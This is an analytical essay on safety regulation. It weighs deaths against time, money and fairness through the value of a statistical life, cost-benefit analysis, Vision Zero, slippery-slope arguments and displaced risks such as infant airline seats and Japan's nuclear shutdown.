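# Minimising Deaths Versus Other Values, and the Slippery-Slope Argument Against Safety Regulation

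## What safety rules trade away, and how the trade is measured

Safety regulation uses law to lower the chance that people die or are injured, through rules such as speed limits, guards on factory machines and crash standards for cars. Almost every such rule requires people to give up some money, time or freedom, which raises the question of how much of these a reduction in danger is worth. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff (2006) notes in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* that a speed limit of 10 miles an hour would virtually end fatal road accidents, and that closing the mines would end injuries to coal miners. Nobody seriously proposes either. Wolff infers that people value things other than safety and, it seems, do not always value safety most.

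The examples show that there is a limit to what people will give up for safety, but they do not show where it is. Finding it requires some way of measuring both the safety gained and what is given up for it.

### Expected deaths and statistical lives

Wolff gives the example of a factory where 1,000 people operate a type of machine that kills 1 in 10,000 of its operators each year. Multiplying the number of operators by the risk to each gives 0.1 expected deaths a year, or one in ten years. This is an average over many such factories. In any single factory, there is about a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies in the ten years, and some chance that two or three people do. A modification that halved the danger would prevent half an expected death over ten years.

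Economists say that the modification saves half a *statistical life*, where one statistical life is one expected death spread over many people as a small risk to each. No one will ever be able to identify the person it saved. An identified life, by contrast, is that of a known person in known danger. In 1987 an eighteen-month-old girl, Jessica McClure, spent 58 hours trapped in a well in Texas, and Americans sent her family more than $700,000. Few people would have donated to preventive care, though the same sum spent on it might well have saved more children.

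Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) looked for its cause in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*. They asked people to rate how important it was to prevent various deaths, varying one feature at a time: how vivid the victim was, how certain the death was, whether the accident had already happened, and what share of the people in danger would be saved. The share mattered most. A rescue at the well saves everyone in a group of one, while a crash barrier saves a handful among millions of drivers. Jenni and Loewenstein doubt that this is a sound basis for policy, because people can usually define the group in danger as broadly or narrowly as they like. For example, if a tenth of a population is susceptible to a disease and all of them die, the death toll is the same as if everyone were susceptible and a tenth died.

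Safety rules deal almost entirely with statistical lives, where the question of cost arises immediately because money spent on one danger can't be spent on another. What that money could have achieved elsewhere is its *opportunity cost*. By Wolff's account, about 6 passengers a year died in British rail accidents in the early 2000s, while about 3,500 people a year died on the roads. Britain had still spent about £585 million on equipment to stop trains that pass a red light, at between £5 million and £20 million for each life saved. A more ambitious system would have cost at least £3.6 billion, or close to £100 million for each passenger saved. There were indications that the money already spent could have saved perhaps ten times as many people on the roads.

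Many analysts conclude that such spending is irrational. Wolff is more cautious, because that conclusion holds only if the sole aim of safety spending is to prevent as many deaths as possible. If people also want to feel safe, or care more about deaths from negligence or malice than about deaths from bad luck, then spending that saves fewer lives may still serve their aims. Analysts who compare road and rail spending have already assumed that deaths are the thing to count.

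### The value of a statistical life

*The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traces the usual way of weighing deaths against other goods to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In 1949 the Air Force asked RAND to design a first strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers to find the one that would do the most damage on a fixed budget. They recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys. Their calculation gave no weight to the lives of the crews. The Air Force, many of whose commanders were former pilots, was furious, and RAND's economists began to ask how to include both lives and dollars in the same calculation.

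Thomas Schelling, an economist who had spent time at RAND, gave the answer that lasted. In 1968 he set aside the worth of a human life as too "awesome" a question for economists and asked instead what reducing the probability of death is worth to the people who may die. They already trade money against that risk whenever they buy a smoke alarm or take a dangerous job for higher pay. The measure is therefore their *willingness to pay*, the most they would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a harm.

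The arithmetic is short. Suppose that a hazard gives each of 100,000 people a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, which makes one expected death. If each of them would pay at most $142 to remove the hazard, the group would pay

100,000 × $142 = $14.2 million

to prevent that one death. This total is the *value of a statistical life*, or VSL: what a group would together pay for small risk reductions that add up to one expected death prevented. Dividing one person's payment by the reduction in that person's risk, $142 ÷ 0.00001, gives the same answer. The figure of $14.2 million is the official one for analyses with a base year of 2025 in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version that took effect in March 2026. British regulators, who speak of the "value of preventing a fatality", used about £1 million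 in 2001.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) warns that the value of a statistical life (VSL) is a value placed on reductions in risk, not on life as such. The figure also cannot be scaled up to large risks. Wolff (2007), in *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, imagines a game of Russian roulette with an adjustable gun. Someone might accept £1 to face a 1-in-2-million chance of death. By simple multiplication, the same person should accept £1 million for a fifty-fifty chance, but few would call a refusal irrational. The department likewise applies a constant VSL only to small risks, where the payment is a small part of a person's income.

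The $142 itself is a weaker point, because economists have to infer it. One method compares wages in safer and riskier jobs. The department took the average of nine such studies, $9.1 million in 2012 dollars, and has since raised it in line with prices and real incomes. It left out two studies whose results, about $22 million and $36 million, it judged implausibly high, so the average depends partly on its judgement. Another method is to ask people what they would pay, but they often offer much the same for a large reduction in risk as for a small one. Wolff suspects that most people can't reliably say what they would pay to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, which seems right.

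The value placed on a life also depends on whose willingness to pay is counted. Rich people will pay more for safety than poor people. The department avoids valuing rich people's lives more highly by using one figure for everybody, whatever their age or income. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried in 2003 to set a lower figure for the elderly, who have fewer years left to lose, a public outcry forced it to back down.

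Given a VSL, one can do a *cost-benefit analysis*, which means adding up all the gains and losses of a policy, usually in money, and preferring the policy with the largest net gain. In Wolff's factory, the modification prevents half an expected death. At £1 million for each death prevented, it is worth buying if it costs less than £500,000. The American figure would raise that ceiling to $7.1 million. The 10 mph limit fails the same test. Preventing all 3,500 British road deaths would be worth £3.5 billion a year, or roughly £60 for each inhabitant, injuries aside. Most people would lose time worth far more than that. The limit would still fail if the VSL were several times too low or too high, but an error that large could easily change the result for a 20 mph limit.

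*Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson, 2025) reports that American agencies have had to perform cost-benefit analyses for major decisions for over forty years, but that many of these analyses contain no reasonably complete estimate of costs and benefits. A cost-benefit analysis can weigh only the effects that someone has included. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on health gains when it sets limits on air pollution. *Regulatory Blind Spots* (Farber, 2026) argues more generally that US agencies now overlook key benefits of the rules they are rolling back. An analysis that counts a rule's costs but not the lives it saves repeats RAND's mistake with the bomber crews.

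### Two complaints against safety rules

In public argument, people often skip this analysis and favour whichever policy would allow the fewest deaths. This is *single-quantity minimisation*, which means choosing the policy that makes one measured quantity as small as possible and giving no weight to anything else. The closest official goal is probably Vision Zero, the road-safety policy that Sweden adopted in 1997, which aims for a road system in which nobody is killed or seriously injured. The obvious objection is that judging a policy only by deaths ignores its effects on other things people value, as well as harms such as injury or the loss of a valuable experience. Anyone who judged speed limits this way would have to prefer 10 mph to 20, whatever the effect on journeys, work and visits to relatives.

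Another objection to safety rules is about where the reasoning behind them leads. Suppose a town lowers its speed limit from 30 mph to 20 because slower traffic kills fewer people. A critic objects that the same reasoning supports 10 mph, and then a ban on cars. This is a *slippery-slope argument*, an argument for refusing an acceptable step because it would commit us to an unacceptable one or help bring it about. Those are separate claims, and a reply to one may not answer the other.

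In its logical form, the argument is that the principle behind the rule implies the ban. If the town's principle is that fewer deaths always justify a lower limit, stopping at 20 would be inconsistent, and the critic is right without having to predict what future councils will do. But the town may hold another principle, for instance that a lower limit is justified when it saves lives and lengthens journeys only modestly. That principle has a *stopping point*, a reason why accepting one rule does not lead to the next. Cost-benefit analysis also provides a stopping point, which in the factory example is £500,000.

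The causal form of the argument is that the rule makes the ban more likely, whatever anyone's principles imply. Drivers might get used to slower traffic, or officials might come to compare each new proposal with 20 mph instead of 30. Having a consistent reason to stop short of a ban doesn't answer this argument, because people can go past a good stopping point anyway. The critic needs evidence about how often this happens. If the rule raises the probability of a ban from *p* to *q*, and the ban would do harm *H*, then the critic may count (*q* − *p*) × *H* against the rule. That amount can be trivial or large enough to be decisive. The mere possibility of a ban adds nothing, because it exists with or without the rule.

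A stopping point can also move for legitimate reasons. The American VSL rose from $9.1 million in 2012 to $14.2 million in 2025. Part of the increase is inflation, but the department also raises the figure as real incomes grow, because it expects richer people to pay more for safety. A rule that failed the test in 2012 may therefore pass it now, although nobody has changed their principles. We would expect this of people who can afford more of something they want, though it may equally look like a slippery slope to a critic.

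### The defenders' starting point

People who would put safety first start from a premise that most of their critics accept, which is that enjoying most other goods depends on being alive and uninjured. A person who dies at thirty loses all the later goods, and a serious injury can prevent someone from enjoying many of them. It is therefore misleading to list life alongside convenience or low prices as if it were the same kind of good.

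The strength of this argument depends on whether one considers the individual or the population. A rule typically reduces an individual's risk only slightly. Someone whose chance of dying this year falls by one in a million can expect to enjoy the other goods almost exactly as before, while the hours lost to the rule are certain. For the individual, then, the argument supports giving great but not unlimited weight to preventing death. Defenders can reply that across the population the deaths are nearly certain too, even though nobody knows in advance who will die. British road deaths were so steady, Wolff observes, that one could safely bet on a figure between 3,000 and 4,000 for the following year.

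Defenders of safety rules also argue from fairness, which doesn't require ranking life above everything else. The people who bear a risk are often not the people who gain from it. When a driver speeds to arrive sooner, a child on the pavement bears part of the danger. A plain sum of costs and benefits ignores this, because the total is the same whoever bears the costs and whoever gets the benefits. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whom Jenni and Loewenstein cite, holds that we should share risks of death equally or in proportion to the expected benefits.

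British regulators have partly adopted this view. They treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers, who earn a wage from the activity, but set the limit at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, on whom others impose the risk. They require no special measures below 1 in a million. Wolff notes that a hazard facing the whole British population could therefore kill 50 people a year without anyone having to spend money on reducing it.

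## What goes wrong when deaths are the only thing minimised

A speed limit is a convenient test of minimising deaths alone, because traffic speed affects both the number of deaths and much of what people give up to avoid them. The model below is an illustration and does not describe a real road. Its figures are invented round numbers, except for the value of a statistical life.

Suppose that cars on some road network cover 1 billion kilometres a year, all at the same speed of *v* km/h, and that the number of deaths a year is

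10 × (*v*/100)⁴

so that ten people a year die at 100 km/h and fewer than one at 50. An hour in the car costs $20 worth of time, and a death counts as $14.2 million, the American figure for 2025. Someone who looks only at deaths has an easy problem. Every lower speed gives fewer of them, so the best speed is zero, at which nobody dies and nobody goes anywhere.

Once time counts too, the total cost in a year is

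$20 × (1 billion/*v*) + $14.2 million × 10 × (*v*/100)⁴

As traffic speeds up, the cost of travel time falls and the cost of deaths rises. The total is lowest at about 81 km/h, where 4.3 people a year die. At that speed, one extra km/h saves about $3 million worth of time and causes 0.21 more deaths, also valued at about $3 million.

| Speed (km/h) | Deaths a year | Cost of time ($ million) | Cost of deaths ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
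|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 2,000 | 0.01 | 2,000 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 667 | 1 | 668 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 400 | 9 | 409 |
| 71 | 2.5 | 282 | 36 | 318 |
| 81 | 4.3 | 247 | 61 | 308 |
| 100 | 10 | 200 | 142 | 342 |

Doubling the value of a life lowers the best speed to about 71 km/h. Doubling the value of time raises it to about 93. With time fixed at $20 an hour, the general solution is

*v*⁵ = 5 × 10¹⁶ / *V*

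where *V* is the value of a statistical life in dollars. Because of the fifth power, even a large error in *V* moves the speed only moderately. The speed reaches zero only if *V* is infinite, which is in effect what a person who minimises deaths alone has assumed.

### Where the fourth power comes from

Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, starts from the fact that kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. He assumes that the number of injury accidents also grows with the square of speed, and that so does the chance that an injury accident is fatal. Under these assumptions, fatal accidents grow with the fourth power of speed. In 1979 Sweden cut the limit on some roads from 110 to 90 km/h to save energy, and average speed fell from 105 to 94 km/h. The model predicts 36 per cent fewer fatal accidents. The actual fall was 52 per cent, with a wide margin of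 error (10 to 90 per cent).

The fourth-power rule describes fatal accidents. Faster crashes also kill more people each, and Nilsson found that the rule underestimates deaths. The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik has since re-estimated the exponent several times. *Modèle de Nilson et d'Elvik* (2019), a note by the French road-safety observatory ONISR, gives his 2009 values for deaths as 4.6 on rural roads and motorways and 3.0 on urban roads. In *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019) pooled 18 estimates for deaths, mostly from changes in speed limits, and arrived at an exponent of 5.5. A curve on which each extra km/h adds the same percentage of deaths fitted their data just as well.

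These disagreements hardly change the best speed: an exponent of 5.5 leaves it at 81 km/h, and the alternative curve gives about 83 km/h. They matter more for the top rows of the table, because the pooled studies cover only average speeds from a little under 50 km/h upwards, and the figures for lower speeds are extrapolated.

The model's omissions are more serious. It leaves out injuries, fuel, noise, fumes and passengers. If each car carried 1.6 people and everyone's travel time counted, the best speed would rise to about 89 km/h. The model also keeps traffic at 1 billion kilometres at every speed, although many people would stay at home if they had to travel at 30 km/h. Drivers also don't follow limits exactly. In Sweden, cutting the limit by 20 km/h lowered average speed by 11 km/h. Elvik similarly argues that analysts know the costs and benefits of road-safety measures too imprecisely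 to identify more than a range of good outcomes. Planners should therefore treat the model's best speed of 81 km/h as roughly 80 km/h.

### The extreme answer

The zero speed limit illustrates a general rule. If a harm keeps falling as people do less of an activity, and only that harm counts, the best policy is to end the activity.

Well before that point, each further death prevented adds an absurd amount of travel time. Slowing the model's traffic from 20 km/h to 10 prevents 0.015 deaths a year, or one death in about 67 years. It adds 50 million hours of travel every year, which is about 5,700 years of people's time. Someone who refuses to put a price on life can still compare the years lost to early death with the years spent travelling. The formula can also be used to calculate the value of life that would justify each limit: $160 million at 50 km/h, $2.1 billion at 30 and $500 billion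 at 10. Those figures hold only for a road like the one in the model. On a street full of pedestrians, the death rate at 50 km/h may be many times higher, and a much lower limit would then be reasonable.

Elvik (1999), in *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?*, interprets the goal of eliminating traffic deaths as one application of a general principle that we should minimise mortality. As long as there is a shortage of organs for transplant, that principle also requires a survival lottery, in which people drawn at random give up their lives for their organs. The lottery lowers the number of deaths because one donor's organs can save several patients.

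Nobody in road safety wants a lottery that kills some people to reduce total deaths, and there are two ways to reject it. One is to say that killing people is wrong even when it reduces the total, which is surely correct. But then the number of deaths is no longer the only thing that matters, and it becomes hard to say why other values should not count as well. The other is to claim only that traffic deaths, rather than all deaths, should be as few as possible. The lottery then no longer follows, but a person who minimises only traffic deaths has no reason to care if a policy causes more deaths elsewhere.

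### Harms outside the count

Leaving time out of a count of deaths makes the count too strict, but leaving out other things, such as injuries, makes it too lax. According to Nilsson's figures, there were about five serious and ten slight injuries for each death in cars involved in injury accidents on Swedish two-lane roads with a 90 km/h limit. At that ratio, the 4.3 deaths in the model would come with about 22 serious injuries. If each serious injury counted for a tenth as much as a death, which is an arbitrary figure, and injuries rose and fell with deaths, the best speed would drop from 81 to about 75 km/h.

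An analysis that counts only deaths can't be corrected just by applying it less strictly. Leaving out travel time lowers the recommended speed and leaving out injuries raises it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

Counting deaths also gives the same weight to a child who loses seventy years of life and an old person who loses two. *How to trade safety against cost, time and other impacts* (2019) proposes stating the effects of road-safety measures as changes in length of life and health, without converting them into money. This would account for both injuries and age, but not time, which policy makers would have to weigh for themselves.

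### Deaths moved elsewhere

The remaining failure should worry even someone who cares only about deaths. A rule that reduces one danger can increase another, which analysts call a *risk-risk trade-off*. If the official count covers only the first danger, the rule will look successful however many people die from the second.

Elvik makes the broadest version of this claim. He designed a hypothetical Vision Zero programme for Norway and estimated that it would cut road deaths from about 300 a year to about 90. It would also be very expensive, and people with less money tend to die earlier. Using Norwegian data, Elvik estimated that one extra death results from every 25 million to 317 million kroner (3.5 to 47.5 million US dollars) of lost income. On the lowest estimate, the programme would cause about 1,355 extra deaths a year while preventing about 210 on the roads, a net increase of about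 1,145.

His figures imply a yearly loss of about 34 billion kroner, since 1,355 × 25 million = 33.9 billion. If *L* is the loss of income that causes one death, the net number of lives saved is

210 − (33.9 billion / *L*)

At 317 million kroner the programme causes only 107 extra deaths and saves about 103 lives on balance. It breaks even at 161 million, well inside Elvik's range, and the figure of 1,145 comes from one end of that range. The calculation shows that such a programme could kill more people than it saves, which is all Elvik concludes from it.

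The weaker premise is that lost income causes deaths at all. Poor people do die younger, but illness also makes people poor, and things like education may affect both income and health. Elvik acknowledges that no study fully meets the usual criteria for causation, though he thinks the balance of evidence favours it. Even if the relationship is causal, the number of deaths must depend on who pays. A tax on the rich would presumably cause fewer deaths than taking the same sum from families already short of food or heating. The idea that very wasteful safety spending causes some deaths seems sound to me, but the estimates are too imprecise to decide a close case.

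The 1999 estimate was for the measures then available, which also limits what one can conclude from the example. Norway had 106 road deaths in 2017 (Elvik and Høye 2020), not far from the 90 that the hypothetical programme would have achieved at great expense. In *The economics of road safety* (2008), Elvik had already expected the largest gains to come from safer cars, and buyers were paying for some of those safety features though no law required them.

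Displacement is more direct when a rule leads people to do something more dangerous instead. American airlines let children under two fly on an adult's lap. Safety advocates have long wanted to require a restraint seat for each child, which would usually mean buying a ticket. Some families might then drive instead, which is riskier than flying. In *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems*, Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003) set out to find how many families would have to switch before the rule caused more deaths than it prevented.

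They first estimated how many deaths a seat could prevent. Children under two boarded American airliners about 6.5 million times a year. At the average rate for 1982 to 2001, 27.7 deaths per 100 million boardings, about 1.8 of them would die each year. A seat might help only in crashes that someone survived, which accounted for 30 per cent of air deaths, or 0.54 of the 1.8. The doctors assumed that in such a crash a child in a seat runs half the risk of an average passenger, and a child on a lap 1.25 times the risk. The difference is three-quarters of the average risk, so the rule would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year.

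To estimate the deaths from extra driving, they assumed that a family would drive 300 more miles for each boarding it gave up. They also assumed that these drivers, sober and about thirty years old, had only 0.3 times the average risk per mile. Even so, the rule would cause a net increase in deaths if more than 5.4 per cent of the families drove. The threshold changed under other assumptions, but it was unlikely to exceed 15 per cent. It is this low because the rule's benefit is so small.

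The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines, estimated how many families would drive, which Newman and colleagues had not done. The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) assumes that a third of families would switch to driving on trips under 500 miles and 5 per cent on trips of 1,000 to 1,499 miles, or about 14 per cent overall. That would add 6.4 billion vehicle-miles over ten years, which at 11.3 deaths per billion miles means 72 more deaths. The FAA expects the rule to save one infant every ten to fifteen years, and it found only three infants in 32 years whom a seat would have saved.

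The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and had asked for the rule, rejects the argument. Its *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004) finds no jump in road deaths during three periods when Americans flew less: the air traffic controllers' strike of 1981, the Gulf War of 1991 and the aftermath of the September 2001 attacks. Between 2000 and 2002, airline boardings fell by 8.3 per cent, while deaths of children under five in vehicles fell from 539 to 472.

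This evidence is too coarse to settle the matter. The FAA predicts about seven extra deaths a year among people of all ages, too few to detect in national totals because better car seats, new vehicles and the state of the economy change those totals by far more. The NTSB has a stronger objection, which is that nobody had data on how families respond to the price. The FAA's diversion rates are assumptions, although a 45 per cent rise in the average family's fares makes some diversion very likely.

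Even if no family switched to driving, Newman and colleagues estimate that the rule would cost about $1.3 billion for each death prevented, assuming $200 a ticket. That is some ninety times the current American value of a statistical life. They also describe an alternative that the FAA had studied and found far superior, which is to let parents reserve the next seat free of charge if the airline can't sell it. That would protect some of the children without giving anyone a reason to drive. In an editorial on the study, Bishai (2003) warned against replacing identifiable air tragedies with an even greater number of predictable car crashes. Reporters would cover a baby's death in an airliner, but no one could identify which road deaths the rule had caused.

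Researchers have used observed data to estimate the displaced deaths from Japan's nuclear shutdown. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, the country's nuclear stations stopped operating and utilities burned fossil fuels instead, which raised the price of electricity. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, find that people responded by using less energy, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result.

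In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell and colleagues compare the deaths from higher prices with the toll of the accident. Radiation was projected to cause 130 deaths eventually, and the evacuation, a safety measure, caused an estimated 1,232. Extrapolated to the whole country, the deaths from higher prices probably exceeded this combined toll within four years.

Japan shut down its other reactors after the accident had already happened, so the decision should be judged by how many future deaths it prevented. Taking the paper's numbers at face value, another accident of the same kind would kill about 1,360 people, so the shutdown would have had to prevent one such accident roughly every four years to break even, which is hard to believe. A defender of the shutdown would have to rely on the chance of a far worse accident, or on something other than deaths, such as the loss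 of people's homes and towns. The price estimate also leaves out any deaths from the smoke of the extra fossil fuel, which would count against the shutdown.

Counting deaths from every cause would correct this kind of error. Someone consistently minimising deaths would oppose the infant-seat rule if enough families drove instead of flying, and the Norwegian programme if Elvik's low estimate were right. However, the wider count would not solve the problem of the zero speed limit.

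### Per kilometre, per person or per crash

Even people who agree to count only road deaths have to decide what to divide them by. Nilsson separates the number of deaths into three factors:

deaths = distance travelled × injuries per kilometre × deaths per injury

A policy can lower the death rate per kilometre and still raise the number of deaths. Suppose a new motorway cuts the death rate on a region's roads from 10 to 8 per billion kilometres, but also makes driving easier, so traffic grows from 1 billion to 1.4 billion kilometres a year. Deaths rise from 10 to 11.2 a year, which makes the average inhabitant 12 per cent more likely to die on the roads, even though each kilometre travelled is 20 per cent safer.

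Deaths per distance travelled and deaths per head of population are both valid measures, but the first treats extra journeys as worth having and the second gives them no value. Choosing between them therefore involves a judgement about the worth of travel, often without anyone noticing. The same ambiguity affects comparisons between self-driving cars and human drivers, and the number of child road deaths, which can fall because children stay indoors.

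Distance is also a poor basis for measuring the risk of flying, because most of the danger does not grow with the length of the flight. Newman and colleagues therefore count the risk of flying per boarding and the risk of driving per mile. On their assumptions, driving is safer when the flight replaces less than about 135 miles of driving.

Roundabouts tend to have more crashes than junctions with traffic lights, but drivers approach them slowly, so the crashes are much less likely to kill or seriously injure anyone. Vision Zero therefore favours roundabouts, whereas engineers who wanted fewer crashes would choose the lights. For a long time road builders did favour designs that reduced crashes, such as wide, straight roads, even though they encouraged speed.

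Counting deaths gives the better answer here, so even a bad measure may be better than the one it replaces. A cost-benefit analysis would usually give the same answer. A roundabout that caused a hundred extra minor crashes for each death it prevented would still be worth having unless each of those crashes did more than $142,000 of harm.

### The case for a single target

Defenders of Vision Zero reply that hardly anyone pursues such a target literally. Sweden has had the policy for almost thirty years and has not banned cars. Defenders say that a government that adopts Vision Zero sets the goal first and treats every compromise as temporary, to be replaced when someone finds a safer arrangement, whereas a cost-benefit analyst makes the compromise first and then adopts the result as the goal. People already think about crime in the way Vision Zero proposes. Police forces have limited budgets,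 but none aims for the economically ideal number of manslaughters.

The estimates in Elvik's 2008 paper support this defence. He projected that Norway would have 338 road deaths in 2012 under existing policy, 189 under a programme chosen by cost-benefit analysis, and 154 under a Vision Zero programme. For Sweden the figures were 528, 316 and 230. In both countries, expected deaths under the two reform programmes were much closer to each other than to the figure for existing policy, and the cost-benefit programme needed no more money than the authorities were already spending. An official following either approach would have done many of the same things over the next few years.

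A single target is also easy to understand and hard to evade, because anyone can check whether more people died this year than last. But the best speed in a cost-benefit model depends on prices that an interested party can adjust, and the public is unlikely to notice. *How to trade safety against cost, time and other impacts* goes further and argues that researchers have not produced credible money values for life, so cost-benefit analysis can't identify the right balance. Rosencrantz, in *Rational Policy Goals*, finds several problems with the Swedish goal but concludes that it is rational because it guides action.

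I find this persuasive as a defence of having the goal, but much less so as a defence of using it to decide particular cases. Someone still has to choose between 81 km/h and 71, and a goal of zero deaths implies only that 71 is better, and that 61 and 51 are better still. An official who settles on one of these limits has made a trade-off without recording the reasons, which is also a way to evade scrutiny.

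People also pursue the goal literally more often than the reply suggests. In the dispute over infant seats, the NTSB's staff rejected the FAA's cost-benefit analysis partly because they considered it "contrary to all reasonable safety practices". Elvik quotes advocates of Vision Zero as holding that people must "always do everything in one's power" to stop anyone from being killed or badly hurt. A government that followed that principle strictly would have had to adopt his hypothetical programme for Norway, whatever its effect on deaths off the roads.

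## Should safety come before other values?

A cost-benefit analyst chooses between 81 km/h and 71 km/h by putting prices on lives and hours. Many defenders of safety rules object to the prices themselves. They think safety ranks above money and convenience, so an official is wrong to give up even a little safety for more of either. If they mean this without limit, they claim *absolute priority* for safety, meaning that no amount of a lower value can outweigh any loss of the higher one. One can also hold that safety deserves much more weight than these prices give it, but not infinite weight, and most of the serious arguments support a view of this kind.

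### The premise of Vision Zero

Few official policies come as close to giving safety absolute priority as Sweden's policy on road safety. Its premise, as Tingvall and Haworth (1999) give it in *Vision Zero*, is that "it can never be ethically acceptable" for people to die or suffer serious injury "when moving within the road transport system". Their rule for the system's designers is that "Life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society." An injury counts as serious if the victim does not physically recover within a certain time. The policy largely leaves aside minor injuries and damaged cars.

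Tingvall and Haworth would let traffic continue, but at speeds set by the force a human body can withstand, because they assume that road users will always make mistakes. A pedestrian hit by a well-designed car is likely to suffer lasting harm above about 30 km/h, so they limit speed to 30 km/h wherever cars and pedestrians can meet. A town that wants faster traffic must first separate the two. The limit is 50 km/h at junctions where one car can hit another from the side, 70 km/h on roads where cars can collide head-on, and 100 km/h or more where neither can happen. These figures assume the best available cars and universal use of seat belts.

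Vision Zero policies also change who is responsible. Under ordinary traffic law, a crash means that some road user has broken a rule. Under Vision Zero, if road users break the rules through ignorance, inability or unwillingness, the designers must take further steps to prevent deaths.

In *This is Vision Zero*, the Swedish Transport Administration (Trafikverket) defends the premise by appealing to consistency. It argues that because nobody accepts deaths as a normal result of going to work or travelling by rail, sea or air, nobody should accept them on the roads. But spending less on rail safety could also make the standards consistent. Tingvall (2022) recalls that the policy did not even have an ideology behind it at the very beginning. A worked-out argument has to come from other sources.

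### What serious injury takes away

In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, the legal scholar Gregory Keating argues that avoiding serious harm should take priority over providing benefits. Death, blindness or the loss of a limb damages the powers that people need to pursue any aim, so it is bad for them whatever they want from life. Few benefits add to those powers in a comparable way. Extraordinary hand-eye coordination is indispensable to a tennis champion but of little use to a law professor, and even great wealth can get in the way of friendships or ambition. Keating bases the priority on people's ability to direct their own lives, not on their happiness.

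Harm in Keating's sense is narrower than loss. A businessman may bankrupt a rival by competing fairly, but he may not break the rival's finger, even though most people would rather have a broken finger than go bankrupt. The priority of avoiding harm therefore limits what people may do to one another and does not depend on how bad an outcome is for the victim.

That is also why Keating thinks cost-benefit analysis suits some decisions and not others. A car buyer can sensibly weigh the price of an extra safety device against its protection, because the same person pays and benefits. When a factory's customers benefit and its workers fall ill, nobody has chosen to trade one for the other. Money can compensate for property damage afterwards. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), a ship's owner saved the ship in a storm by keeping it tied to someone else's dock, and the court made the owner pay for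 the damage to the dock. No payment restores a life, so Keating argues that the terms of a deadly risk must be fair in advance, both to those who bear it and to those who gain. Contractualist philosophers have developed this idea in detail.

He does not claim that safety has absolute priority. People cannot farm, build or drive without putting others at some risk of death, and giving up all such activities would cripple everyone's plans as surely as injury does. He aims to remove significant risks, leaving one in place only for the sake of something comparably important.

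That qualification matters because some benefits do add to basic powers, such as learning to read, a wheelchair or a first job. If a safety rule makes a poor family go without such things, Keating's own reasoning counts against the rule. His argument therefore supports ranking safety above convenience, but it helps much less when a rule would take away someone's livelihood. It is also weaker for road safety than for factory safety, since most people who gain from fast traffic also face its dangers. Children and others who do not drive are the clearest exceptions.

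### Four standards and one hazard

Keating compares three standards of precaution in American regulation. Under the *safe-level* standard, regulators reduce a risk until it is no longer significant, whatever the cost. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from pesticide residues on food, with an extra safety margin for infants and children.

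The *feasible* standard requires people to reduce a significant risk as far as they can without destroying the activity that causes it. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 applies this standard to workplaces. Since 1990, the Clean Air Act has required the greatest reduction in hazardous air pollutants that the EPA judges achievable, taking cost into account.

Under the *cost-justified* standard, precautions stop where a further dollar would prevent less than a dollar's worth of harm. Its main general basis is an executive order rather than a statute, issued in the early 1980s by the Reagan administration, which required agencies to perform cost-benefit analyses of significant rules unless the law forbade it. By one count that Keating cites, only two of ten major regulatory statutes from the 1960s to the 1980s expressly authorise agencies to balance costs and benefits in their core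 work.

British law has a rule that lies between the feasible and cost-justified standards. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had already interpreted those words in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after a miner was killed when a mine roadway collapsed. It held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A precaution that costs somewhat more than it is worth is therefore still compulsory. There is no fixed ratio for gross disproportion.

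A hypothetical example shows how much these standards differ. Suppose 20,000 workers use a solvent that kills 10 of them a year, and their industry makes $200 million a year in profit. Three precautions are available, each building on the one before.

| Precaution | Extra cost a year | Deaths a year afterwards | Extra cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | $20 million | 4 | $3.3 million |
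| Enclosed machines | $60 million | 2 | $30 million |
| Sealed rooms | $400 million | 0.02 | $202 million |

If we value a statistical life at $14.2 million, the cost-justified standard requires only the fans, and four workers a year still die. The feasible standard also requires the enclosed machines, because the industry can pay $80 million out of its profits and survive. It does not require the sealed rooms, because they would bankrupt most of the factories. The safe-level standard requires the sealed rooms anyway, if we treat a yearly risk of one in a million as insignificant.

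Under the British rule, the fans are plainly compulsory. The enclosed machines cost about twice the value of the lives they save, and lawyers could argue about whether that is grossly disproportionate. The sealed rooms cost 14 times the value of the lives they save, which is surely grossly disproportionate.

### Is safety paramount?

Richard Allsop, a British transport researcher, objects that people use the roads to live full lives, and that some risk of death is an acceptable part of that. "Safety is for living," he writes; "living is much more than just keeping safe." Elvebakk (2005), in *Ethics and road safety policy*, objects to Vision Zero's rule that life and health can never be exchanged for anything else. Taken literally, the rule would require preferring one piece of life-saving equipment to any amount of better housing or schooling. She observes that very few ethicists would support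 such a ranking.

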